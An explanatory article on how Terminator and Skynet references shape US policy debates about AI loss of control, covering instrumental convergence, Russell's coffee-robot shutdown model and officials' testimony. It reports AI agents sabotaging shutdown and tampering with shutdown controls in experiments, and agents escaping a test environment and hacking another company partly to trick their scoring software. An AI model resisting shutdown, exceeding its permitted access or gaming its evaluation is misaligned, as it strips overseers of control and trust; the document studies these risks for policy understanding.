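# Terminator and Skynet references in policy arguments about AI risk

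## What do people mean when they bring up The Terminator in a debate about AI?

*The Terminator* is a 1984 science-fiction film directed by James Cameron. In the film and its sequels, humanity is at war with Skynet, a fictional military computer network that attacks people when its operators try to switch it off. People still bring up the film and Skynet in debates about artificial intelligence (AI), but they do not all mean the same thing. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, asked the technology executive Elon Musk how likely it was that machines would take over the world as in the films. Musk put the odds at 10 to 20 percent within ten years, Tribune News Service reported. In 2016, General Paul Selva, then the second-ranking officer in the US armed forces, used "Terminator conundrum" to mean the problem of weapons that can make and carry out life-or-death decisions before people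 have agreed on the rules. Kellman and Bahr (2026) recall his phrase in *James Cameron tried to warn us*, an Associated Press story.

### The part of the plot that matters

The backstory of the Terminator films is relevant to policy in a way that the time travel and human-looking robot assassins mostly aren't, though it takes up only a few lines of dialogue and they fill most of the screen time. In the first film, a soldier from the future explains that the military connected its defence computers to everything and trusted them to run it all. The network came to see all humans as a threat, including those on its own side, and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them.

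*Terminator 2* (1991) adds dates and a sequence of events. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (Burton, Koenig and colleagues, 2017) reprints the scene as a case study for university teachers. A company, Cyberdyne Systems, becomes the largest supplier of military computers. Stealth bombers fitted with its hardware fly without crews and have a perfect operational record. Skynet's funding bill passes, the network goes online on 4 August 1997, and humans no longer make strategic defence decisions. Skynet learns very fast and becomes self-aware in the early hours of 29 August. Its operators panic and try to shut it down. Skynet then launches nuclear missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counter-attack will destroy its enemies at home, and three billion people die.

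In the story, Skynet doesn't look dangerous when people give it power. The bombers have performed flawlessly, and Burton and colleagues ask students whether deploying Skynet was rational given that record. They also ask why its self-awareness frightened the operators into trying to turn it off. Retellings can omit the shutdown attempt. In Kellman and Bahr's summary, the network becomes self-aware and then launches its attack, so the war seems to follow from self-awareness rather than from a struggle over who can turn the machine off.

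### The warning without the film

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system that acts against their wishes. The argument that this could happen starts from how companies build these systems. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting it repeatedly until its outputs score well, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. This process can leave the system with aims its developers did not intend. Good test scores do not rule this out, since a system may score well for reasons that no longer hold once it is in use.

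Suppose such a system can also make plans and carry them out over days or weeks. According to an argument researchers call instrumental convergence, it would then find it useful to stay running, gain resources and remove obstacles, almost regardless of its final goal. A program that books freight and a program that proves theorems do very different jobs, but neither can finish its job after someone has switched it off. Each therefore has a reason to prevent the switch-off, even if it has no fear of death or dislike of people.

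A weak system that resists being shut down is a nuisance, because the people in charge notice and turn it off anyway. The concern grows with capability and is greatest for superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Such a system might foresee the shutdown, conceal what it was doing or copy itself onto other computers, and people might find out only when it was too late to stop it.

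People doubt every step of this argument. Some expect engineers to catch bad aims early, while others doubt that trained systems will pursue any aim so single-mindedly. In 2017 Burton and colleagues judged runaway growth in machine intelligence to be improbable but with extremely high stakes. Robert Atkinson, founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, told members of the House of Representatives in April 2026, "I don't think it's going to kill us." In the same remarks, he urged the federal government to fund AI safety research seriously, saying that people need to know much more about how the models work (Office of Congressman Dave Min, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, 2026).

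Legislators can make the case in equally plain language. In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into another company, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu said the government needed "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models" (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026).

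### Two debates under one title

Selva's conundrum belongs to a separate and older policy debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision. Campaigners against these weapons call them killer robots. Watts and Bode, two scholars whom Curtin quotes in *Apocalypse Delayed*, describe references to the Terminator franchise as "an ubiquitous feature" of both the study and the popular imagination of these weapons.

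When the reference is to autonomous weapons, the argument is over whether people should choose to delegate killing to machines. Opponents predict an arms race and expect the technology to reach repressive governments and terrorist groups. Supporters answer that it would take soldiers out of the line of fire and might follow the laws of war more reliably than frightened humans do. People also disagree about which weapons count as autonomous. For decades, the US Navy has had a ship-mounted gun that, once a sailor sets it to automatic, shoots down incoming missiles faster than a person could react. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, observes that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

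Loss of control involves no such choice. An AI system can slip out of its developers' control without having a weapon, and an autonomous weapon can do exactly what its owners intended. The remedies also have little in common. For weapons, governments discuss a treaty ban or legal review of each new system before deployment. For loss of control, proposals include shutdown powers and legal liability for developers. Burton and colleagues accordingly list "Should AI systems be allowed to kill?" and "Should we worry about superintelligence?" as separate questions for a course, and they note that their Skynet case study touches only tangentially on the first.

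In *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons* (2020), Christopher Ford, then a US assistant secretary of state, complained that people "frequently conflated" the weapons talks with wider AI debates, which made both needlessly difficult to think about. Ford was arguing against a ban, so he had an interest in keeping the weapons question narrow. His complaint is still fair, and the film's plot helps explain the confusion. Skynet's makers first delegate decisions about nuclear war to a machine and then lose control of it. Someone who says "Skynet" may be thinking of either the delegation or the loss of control, and a listener may assume the other.

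The Associated Press story by Kellman and Bahr covers two different problems that people have likened to Skynet. It opens with the OpenAI hack, which people had nicknamed "Skynet Day". It then turns to war and describes Lavender, software the Israeli military uses to rank people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants. The story quotes a Reddit user who announced that Skynet had arrived under a pleasant name, and then presents Selva's conundrum. The Israeli military built Lavender to help pick out targets and used it for that purpose. It says that analysts examine each target independently with senior officers. OpenAI, by contrast, had not meant its model to leave the test environment. Requiring a human to approve every strike would not have addressed the hack, and a power to shut down rogue models would not address Lavender. A legislator who read the story quickly could conclude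 that one law would deal with both.

### Where officials meet the reference

How much a stray film reference matters depends partly on the occasion. Witnesses at a public hearing address legislators in front of reporters and cameras, and their words stay on the record. On 30 September 2026 a subcommittee of the Senate's homeland security committee questioned AI researchers, legal scholars and cybersecurity experts about "rogue" AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, as LaCasse reported in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. The chairman, Josh Hawley of Missouri, used the session to call for new AI regulation, which put him at odds with much of the Republican Party and with the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Witnesses at such hearings usually have a few minutes for an opening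 statement and then answer questions in brief rounds, so a witness asked about *The Terminator* has only seconds to accept the comparison or correct it.

Legislators can raise the risks of AI without mentioning the film. At the House roundtable where Atkinson spoke, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". The only reference to science fiction in the account from Congressman Dave Min's office was a compliment from Eric Burlison of Missouri, who said that a panellist's automated factories were the closest thing to *Star Trek* he had ever seen.

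In a speech, the speaker controls the wording and has no opponent to answer. A speech can reach anyone, but most people will hear only one line of it. President Donald Trump's remarks in September 2026, made by telephone to a live panel with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, worked much like a speech, though they were less formal. Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" and warned that slowing down could benefit China. The line that made the headline of Nair's report, *'Robots Will Not Be Taking Over'*, was about robots. That denial is easy to remember because the films picture the danger as robots, but it does not answer the argument about loss of control, which does not depend on robots.

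Private briefings allow more time and a smaller audience. A senator can ask a naive question, or a question about a film, without seeing it on the news that evening. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September 2026, with an hour set aside for three speakers: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks; Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for caution about AI; and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had investigated the OpenAI hack. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reported that no AI company was due to speak. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) had reported the plan a week ahead, but outsiders have to rely on those who attended for what was said. *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026) reported that Tegmark afterwards described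 lawmakers as taking AI risks more seriously. His account is useful, but he is an advocate who wants a federal regulator for AI and has reason to see progress.

Journalists can also bring in the film themselves. On the night of the Sanders briefing, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass a bill that would require AI companies to have a kill switch. Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked it on procedural grounds, saying it would be "crazy" to regulate an entire industry on the floor in one day. Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'* (2026) described the Senate as grappling with "Terminator" fears.

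### Framing, priming and the giggle factor

A reference to The Terminator can frame a debate about AI. Framing means describing the same matter in different words or images, which may change how people judge it. Lieu presented the AI Kill Switch Act as a matter of government authority over dangerous products. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) instead described a hypothetical AI that disables air traffic control and locks out its operators, then said that "science fiction scenarios like this" had inspired the bill.

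Priming means bringing an idea to mind before asking a question, to see whether it changes the answer. A researcher might mention *The Terminator* to half the people in a survey and then ask everyone an identically worded question about military robots. Any difference between the two halves' answers then comes from the reminder.

The giggle factor is the tendency of a subject to draw laughter or embarrassment, which makes officials reluctant to raise it. It can deter even a legislator who privately finds the argument convincing but fears how colleagues and voters will react. The effect also varies with events. By September 2026, after insiders at the AI company Anthropic had warned that AI could end humanity, one House Democrat was calling for Congress to act "with urgency", as Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*.

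These effects can work against each other in the same meeting. A legislator new to the subject may understand the idea of a machine that resists shutdown sooner from Skynet than from a definition, but may also come away thinking the danger is an army of metal soldiers. A senator can joke about the film at no risk, but the panel's laughter may damage the reputation of the scientist who is testifying. Experiments can separate some of these effects, but most have tested the general public, and officials and their staff may react differently. Does the association with *The Terminator* hurt people who warn about loss of control, help them or make little difference, and for which speakers and listeners?

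## How closely does the film match the argument about loss of control?

People with similar views of AI risk can disagree about whether it is like *The Terminator*. In March 2021 Matt Yglesias, a host of the podcast *The Weeds*, played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked the journalist Kelsey Piper whether the danger was real. Piper answered that AI risk doesn't look much like the film. She thought science fiction had damaged work on AI risk because people picture robots that come to hate humanity and start shooting, which they naturally find ridiculous. In a 2018 interview with Sam Harris, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of the dangers of superintelligence, had complained about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article. He said nobody sensible on his side believed that computer chips would spontaneously start wanting to do harm.

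A writer using the name skluug quoted both statements and disagreed with them in *AI Risk is like Terminator; Stop Saying It's Not*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the website of a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI. Skluug would have answered yes to Yglesias's question. Skluug based the case for concern on two claims, that people may build AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals, and argued that these claims make a plausible film plot for the same reason they make a serious worry. Skluug also called it dishonest to deny the resemblance just because the film sounds silly, but later softened that charge.

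The resemblance is much closer on some points than on others.

| Point | In the films | In the argument about loss of control | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Skynet sees people as a threat and fights back when they try to unplug it | A system with some other goal removes whatever could stop it, or takes what people need | Good on shutdown, silent on the rest |
| Speed | 25 days from going online to self-awareness, then war | Hours to decades, depending on the author | Fits one version |
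| Number of systems | One network commands every machine | One system, many copies or many different systems | Fits one version |
| Means of attack | Nuclear missiles, then robot soldiers | Hacking, money, persuasion, perhaps weapons | Mostly poor |
| People's chances | A long war that people win | Against superintelligence, possibly no war at all | Poor |
| Remedy | Blow up the laboratory, or fight | Check a system's aims before release and keep the power to correct it | Poor |

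### Skynet's motive

Piper and Harris both objected to the idea of machines that hate. Skluug replied that there is no such hatred in the plot. According to the films' dialogue, Skynet attacks people because they can stop it, which is instrumental convergence. Skluug suspected that critics had confused the film with *The Matrix*, in which an AI villain calls humanity a plague. Skynet is more like HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which attacks the crew after they discuss shutting it down because it believes the shutdown would endanger the mission.

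By contrast, Eden (2016) called Skynet malevolent in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, and complained that critics of AI warnings often attack film plots instead of the warnings. The film's dialogue supports skluug's reading. But machines hunt and shoot people for much of the film, and an official who last saw it decades ago probably remembers that better than a few lines of backstory.

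Eden's own account of the danger also includes a kind of harm that the film leaves out. According to the report, serious authors worry about indifference, as when people building a motorway destroy an anthill despite having nothing against ants. Eden borrows an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips converts first the earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. The people who die need not have threatened it, because they were living on top of material it could use. Instrumental convergence therefore covers harm both to people who might switch a machine off and to people who merely have something it needs, but Skynet's story contains only the first kind.

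The film also ties the attack to the moment Skynet becomes self-aware. The argument doesn't depend on self-awareness, because a system can have a reason to avoid shutdown without any inner experience.

### Why would a machine want power?

Piper and Yudkowsky think that the danger is real but that the film describes it badly. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador rejected both the film and the warning in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They argued that intelligence is the ability to gain knowledge and skills and use them to pursue a goal, but that the goal itself comes from elsewhere. In animals it came from natural selection, which favoured creatures that survived and reproduced. Intelligence also helped individual primates to dominate others, so people have come to think that intelligence and dominance go together. Yet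 orangutans are clever too, and they live largely solitary lives in which females do not seek dominance at all. LeCun and Zador argued that AI never needed a survival instinct because it never went through natural selection, and that it can serve whatever goals people set for it.

LeCun and Zador did expect armies to weaponise AI and workers to lose jobs to it. They also allowed that superintelligent robots might one day fight a world war, but said the robots would still be under human command and only people would be to blame.

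The standard reply, instrumental convergence, is older than their article. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for it in 2008. Bostrom later listed five shared subgoals: preserving oneself, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring more resources. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes his observation that even agents that don't value their own survival for its own sake would often "care instrumentally to some degree" about it.

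Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, gave the best-known version of the reply in the public argument under LeCun's link to the article. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Russell described a simple mathematical model in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a human will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

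Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point and the chance of a switch-off is 1 in 100. A robot that leaves the human alone will score 0.99 on average, and a robot that presses the button will score 1. Pressing is the best strategy even though nobody has given the robot hatred, ambition or a survival instinct, and it would still be the best strategy if the chance were one in a million.

Zador asked who had decided that this was the best strategy. He suggested that people might retaliate, or might build protector robots to stop the coffee robots. In the same arithmetic, if pressing the button brings a 5 in 100 chance that somebody stops the robot, pressing scores 0.95 and the robot should leave the human alone. Disabling the human is the better choice whenever the chance of being switched off exceeds the chance that the attempt backfires. Russell was right about his model, and Zador was right that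 the real world adds risks. But those risks shrink as a system gets better at predicting, hiding or preventing retaliation, so Zador's reassurance is weakest for superintelligence, which is the most worrying case. Zador also suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch. Russell pointed out that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wanted to avoid.

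LeCun listed several safeguards of uneven quality. He wrote that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to protect itself. That works for an errand, but many jobs have no end, including Skynet's job of defending a country. He also argued that engineers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and that they could add rules later if they had missed something. Adding rules assumes that the machine lets engineers do so, which is the point in dispute. His remaining points were that any machine is physically vulnerable, as people are to viruses, and that a specialised machine could always beat a rogue one with similar computing power.

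In the sharpest exchange, LeCun said that his employer, Facebook, had stopped ranking posts purely by clicks several years earlier, which showed that people can correct a bad objective. Russell replied that Facebook's capable engineers had still given a very powerful system the wrong objective in the first place. Yoshua Bengio, also an AI researcher, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. That seems a fair summary of their positions. Bengio also said the discussion was quite different from the Terminator scenarios in the media.

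### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Theorists have since made the claim more precise and more modest. In 2021 researchers proved that, in mathematical models of the kind Russell used, the best strategies tend to keep options open, and a machine has no options after a shutdown. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that the claim is weaker than its supporters say. Gallow finds that an agent with random desires will be biased towards some choices but is not guaranteed to make them. These biases include keeping its present desires and preferring "choices which afford more choices later on", as *The Veto Variable* notes. Even a bias worries the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who count instrumental convergence among their main challenges to the hope that people can give very powerful AI human values.

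Experiments have advanced the argument more than theory has. In 2025 researchers reported that AI agents working on simple maths problems had sabotaged attempts to shut them down. In *Instrumental Choices* (2026), Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko say ambiguous instructions may explain much of that behaviour, and they designed a test to avoid the problem. They gave agents seven realistic office tasks, each with an official route and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. In one task, the agent has to finish some analyses before the computer it is using goes out of service. It can ask for an extension or tamper with the shutdown controls.

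Ten models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of those cases. When the researchers blocked the official route, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points, whereas telling the agent that success was critical had no comparable effect. This is roughly what one would expect from Russell's robot, because agents broke the rules most when that was the only way to finish. But the results are far from showing that capable systems generally behave like this, because the agents kept to the rules in most runs, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues counted some ordinary rule-breaking alongside self-preservation.

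More training towards a goal doesn't always make a model's reasoning more worrying. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, followed a small model through a stage of training that rewards answers a computer can check, such as solutions to maths problems. They used 76 prompts to look for reasoning about evading shutdown, deceiving people and similar behaviour. Such reasoning appeared in 25 percent of answers before this stage, 46 percent early in it and 12 percent by the end. The exact figures are uncertain because an AI model graded the answers, and a second AI grader agreed with it only 69 percent of the time. The prompts also tested what the model wrote, which may differ from what it would do with real tools.

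LeCun and Zador were largely right about instinct, but this supports their conclusion less than they expected. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, reviewed tests in which agents resisted deactivation or tried to copy themselves, and attributed the behaviour to goals, tools and awareness of the situation, not to survival instincts. In January 2026, *Institutional AI* (2026) could still cite a review that had found no clear case of an AI system seeking power fully and intentionally. The OpenAI hack came six months later. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the most common reason agents gave for joining the hack was to learn how the software scoring their test worked so that they could trick it, which is closer to the coffee robot example than to a bid for world domination.

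LeCun hasn't changed his mind. He told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents and that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He thinks the test environments were leaky and badly designed, and that the incidents were entirely preventable. Russell could agree with nearly all of that, because the coffee robot also does exactly what its makers asked. The two still disagree about whether engineers will reliably build the safeguards. LeCun added that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, which is hard to reconcile with his 2019 argument that only very stupid or incompetent people would leave the safeguards out.

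Fewer of Yann LeCun's peers now agree with him. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, are both deeply concerned. But Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, shares his skepticism. In an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, Jordan calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term".

The evidence so far supports the narrow claim that a system without any survival instinct will sometimes work around human controls that interfere with its task. The broader claim, that almost any sufficiently capable system would do so, is still a prediction. Skynet's motive is a fair but extreme illustration of the narrow claim.

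### One network, one morning

Skynet decides humanity's fate in a microsecond. Skluug thought this fairly faithful to one school of thought, associated with Yudkowsky and Bostrom, in which a single AI quickly becomes able to endanger everyone. Many people expect a slower process. LeCun told reporters in Seoul in October 2026 that AI improves gradually and across many fields, so no all-powerful system can suddenly appear and rule humanity, according to a Korean-language report by 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. A month earlier, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had warned that AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months, according to Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. Even that forecast allows far more time than the film does.

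Gradual progress would not by itself keep people in control. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has described a future in which society comes to rely on many AI systems that seek influence, and then breaks down when they fail. The journalist Dylan Matthews used this scenario in a Vox article arguing that an AI disaster would be creepier than *The Terminator*. Matthews took "influence" to mean persuasion, but Christiano wrote in a comment that skluug quotes that he meant influence over resources in general, with control of the military as a central example. He added that this scenario "really is more like Terminator". The film's single network is therefore a poor guide to how many systems might be involved, but its picture of machines in command of weapons is less far-fetched than Matthews's readers might have supposed.

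### Robots and a winnable war

Readers who replied to skluug's post objected more to the robots. Several said the film places the danger in androids, when it comes from intelligence, which needs no body. *Terminator 3* (2003) does better on this point because its Skynet turns out to be software spread across ordinary computers, with no central machine to shut down, but few people remember the series for that. Skluug conceded that humanoid robots were a particularly unlikely route to a takeover but defended the image, arguing that any single route is unlikely and this one is at least easy to picture.

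The war itself is a bigger problem for the comparison. Soldiers ambush machines, blow them up and eventually win. One reader complained that for every ten minutes the films spend on the real issue, they spend three hours undermining it with fights that people can win. A superintelligence would have no reason to begin a fair fight. Skluug accepted that the film hardly tries to portray superintelligence, probably because there would be no story if people stood no chance. Skluug suggested that "worse than Terminator" would then be the honest description of the risk.

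Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, made the same point at the start of his book *Smarter Than Us* with a joke about an unarmed laptop that is plainly more dangerous than a Terminator. Skynet sends the Terminator to destroy a rival AI, a program on a small laptop in a university IT department. The Terminator shoots up the room and is about to fire a last bullet when the AI scrolls a message across the screen, offering to help the Terminator's master.

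This part of the comparison depends on accepting that superintelligence is possible and would be far more powerful than humans. Anyone who shares LeCun's view that machines remain vulnerable to physical attack, and that defensive AI would beat a rogue one, may find the film's long war too pessimistic. But for people who make the loss-of-control argument, that long war is the most misleading part of the series.

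### Mistaken policies the film could suggest

A legislator who took the film's robots literally might require licences for humanoid machines or restrict who may arm them. Such rules could have other merits, but they would not have applied to the OpenAI agents, which had no bodies. Rules aimed at loss of control would have to cover the most capable models, the computers they run on, and the passwords and accounts they can reach.

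The self-awareness scene could lead officials to look for signs of consciousness or malice. An inspector looking for those signs might pass Russell's coffee robot as safe because it is polite and its only goal is to fetch coffee, yet raise the alarm over a harmless chatbot that had just written a villain's speech at a user's request. A better test, like the one Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran, is to block the permitted route and watch what the system does. LeCun and Zador's article could lead officials to a different error, which is to ban programmers from building in a survival instinct and assume that this solves the problem. The ban would not cover Russell's robot, because nobody has to program a survival instinct into it.

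If officials expect a war, they may leave the problem to the armed forces and wait for the first attack. Since people may be unable to correct a superintelligent system, most of the useful work comes before anything looks like an attack. The kind of defensive AI LeCun proposed also has to exist before then. Bengio thought Russell was worried that such machines would carry weapons and might have the same faults in their goals as the systems they were meant to control.

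Skynet is also a single military project, which makes it natural to focus on keeping AI away from nuclear weapons. That rule is sensible regardless of the film, but it would do nothing about a commercial company whose model escapes a test environment. An off switch at one data centre wouldn't help much either if a system had already copied itself elsewhere, so a law on shutdown must also cover preventing and tracing copies.

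The heroes of *Terminator 2* try to save the world by destroying Cyberdyne's laboratory. The plan is reasonable in the story because only one company has the crucial invention. Several companies in more than one country now build advanced AI, so closing one would not stop the others. Eden doubted that even a general ban would work, expecting it to drive research into unmonitored private laboratories. Others may consider a ban more workable, but it would need inspectors, agreement between governments and a means of enforcement. The technical remedy would be even harder to show on screen, because researchers would have to find out what goals a system actually has and correct them before it becomes able to prevent this.

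## How have officials and witnesses used these references on the record?

American officials and expert witnesses have used *The Terminator* for almost opposite purposes. One general brought it up to ask for a national debate about intelligent weapons, and another named Skynet to say the armed forces were nowhere near it. Some members of Congress mention the film to move the discussion to privacy or discrimination. A few have used science fiction to alarm their colleagues.

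The quotations below run from 2016 to 2025 and include a few from people who cited a different film or made a different comparison. They show how speakers used these references but not what effect the references had, because nobody knows how the same audience would have responded to the same remarks without the film. The list also favours speakers with a memorable phrase, since a search for "Skynet" misses a senator who made the same point in other words.

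| Date | Speaker | Occasion | Reference | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | Gen. Paul Selva | Think-tank talk | "Terminator conundrum" | Warning, and asking for a debate |
| June 2018 | Rep. Barbara Comstock (Republican) | House hearing | *The Terminator*, *The Matrix*, *Blade Runner* | Explaining a term |
| 2019 | Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan | Senate hearing | Skynet | Reassuring |
| May 2019 | Rep. Brad Sherman (Democrat) | Statement to a House committee | "A science fiction movie" | Warning |
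| July 2023 | Stuart Russell, witness | Written Senate testimony | *The Terminator* and two other films | Warning, and correcting the films |
| September 2023 | Dewey Murdick, witness | Senate hearing | Skynet | Ranking threats by urgency |
| September 2023 | Sen. Cory Booker (Democrat) | Press interview | "Terminator nightmare" | Turning to nearer harms |
| October 2023 | Rep. Valerie Foushee (Democrat) | House hearing | "The world of science fiction" | Turning to nearer harms |
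| December 2023 | A technology think tank | Statement to a Senate forum | Fears about a particle collider | Dismissing |
| September 2024 | Sen. Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Senate hearing | "Very far from science fiction" | Warning |
| November 2024 | Rep. Jay Obernolte (Republican) | Press interview | Evil robots from a "Terminator" movie | Turning to nearer harms |
| June 2025 | Rep. Raja Krishnamoorthi (Democrat) | House hearing | A clip from *The Matrix* | Warning |
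| September 2025 | Samuel Hammond, witness | House hearing | "Science fiction or marketing hype" | Warning |

### A general asks for a debate

Selva used his phrase on 21 January 2016 at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. The moderator, Michael O'Hanlon, had asked him about uncrewed submarines and truck convoys and had not mentioned the film. According to the Brookings transcript, *Trends in Military Technology and the Future Force* (2016), Selva replied that engineers could already build self-driving vehicles for land, sea and air. He thought the harder question was whether people were willing to let one attack an enemy. He asked what would happen once such a vehicle had AI and could kill, and how anyone would know "what's in the vehicle's mind".

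The phrase belongs mainly to the debate about autonomous weapons. As well as raising delegation, Selva asked how people could know with certainty what the machine was going to do, which is close to the starting point of the argument about loss of control. O'Hanlon objected that a sea mine that detonates when it detects a particular sound is already a simple version of the same thing. Selva disagreed and called such weapons "robotic, but not intelligent". Engineers know what a mine will do because they write its rule and test it, but they cannot say the same of a weapon that learns for itself what a target looks like. Selva was willing to let a machine learn to identify a target, as long as a human then decided whether to attack it.

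Selva used the film reference to say that the question was too big for the Pentagon to settle alone. O'Hanlon asked whether he was trying to start a national debate, suggesting that without one, a classified programme might leak and people would wonder if the Pentagon had gone crazy. Selva said the debate should be national and international. Nobody in the room seems to have found the film reference funny, although the transcript records laughter at a joke O'Hanlon made a little later.

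Garamone wrote near the top of *Vice Chairman*, a report for the Pentagon's news service, that Selva had told a packed room that the world would face the "Terminator Conundrum" sooner rather than later.

By the end of that August, coverage had come to focus on the film. Selva had discussed similar issues in public with Kathleen Hicks, who worked at another think tank. A Defense Department article about the event, which survives as European Security's *DoD Studies 'Terminator' Weapons Conundrum, Selva Says*, summarised the films' plot, and its writer commented that the idea behind them might not be so far-fetched. A week later Grobe (2016), in *Pentagon is worrying about 'Terminator' coming true. Seriously*, attributed that comment to Selva, along with his estimate that the capability was "a decade or so away". According to the headline of the Free Beacon's *No. 2 U.S. Military Officer* (2016),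 Selva said that adversaries might build a "Terminator". His quoted words made the narrower claim that somebody might try to build a completely autonomous system. He wanted some way to punish anyone who did, though he expected people to break any international law on the subject.

In January, Selva asked whether people should let a machine decide to kill. Seven months later, newspapers were explaining Skynet to their readers. Selva had chosen the name himself, so he had little reason to object when reporters connected it to the film.

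At a House roundtable in April 2026, Representative John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that an AI system might stop US forces from taking lethal action because it had reached its own conclusion about what was moral, Newsday reported. This is the reverse of the Skynet scenario, in which the AI kills against its operators' wishes, but in both cases the military has lost control of the system.

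### Reassurance

In May 2017, members of both parties founded a congressional AI Caucus. One of its aims was to persuade the government and other lawmakers that self-driving cars and similar machines were not evil, according to an NPR story carried by the Pennsylvania station WPSU (2017). The caucus was responding to Elon Musk and others, who had recently called AI a threat to civilisation. The story opened with a picture of a full-size Terminator robot on display in Tokyo.

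Officials can also mention the film simply because they know their listeners are already thinking about it. Barbara Comstock, a Virginia Republican, opened a House hearing in June 2018 by explaining the difference between narrow AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that behaves intelligently across a wide range of mental tasks. Comstock (2018) said that a machine that excels at poker could not parallel park her car. She then told science-fiction fans that the definition of AGI might remind them of scenes from *Blade Runner*, *The Matrix* or *The Terminator*. She used the films to help define a term, without needing to take a position on whether they were realistic.

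Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was more direct. In 2019 he told a Senate subcommittee that the military was far from Skynet. He was well placed to know what technology the armed forces had at the time, and his statement about it is hard to fault. It is also compatible with Selva's estimate, since something a decade away is still far off. But it described only the present, so a senator could not learn from it whether the military was moving towards such a system or whether a private company might get there first.

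In May 2023, just after OpenAI head Sam Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee, reporters at the Capitol asked him how quickly AI could become "self-aware" if Congress did not regulate it. Altman said there was a huge amount of speculation about that and urged people to think of AI as a "tool" and not a "creature". Fox News, not Altman, made the comparison to the film, in its article *Anti-'Terminator': AI not a 'creature' working toward self-awareness, OpenAI CEO Altman says*.

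Altman's answer fitted the question, but the question's stress on self-awareness came from the film, not from the argument about loss of control. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, later recalled Altman's testimony that his worst fear was that AI could cause significant harm to the world. Someone who read only the report about tools and creatures would have missed that fear.

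### Dismissal

Outright dismissal is easier to find among think tanks than among legislators. In December 2023 the Senate held a forum on "doomsday scenarios", one of a series at which senators heard from outside experts. Robert Atkinson's Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) submitted a *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), which compared warnings about AI with an earlier scare about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. According to ITIF, a 1993 popular science book nicknamed the Higgs boson the "God particle", the name spread to novels, films and television, and people began calling the accelerator the "God machine". Some feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the earth, and press coverage made the fear worse. The accelerator ran without destroying the earth, and physicists found the particle.

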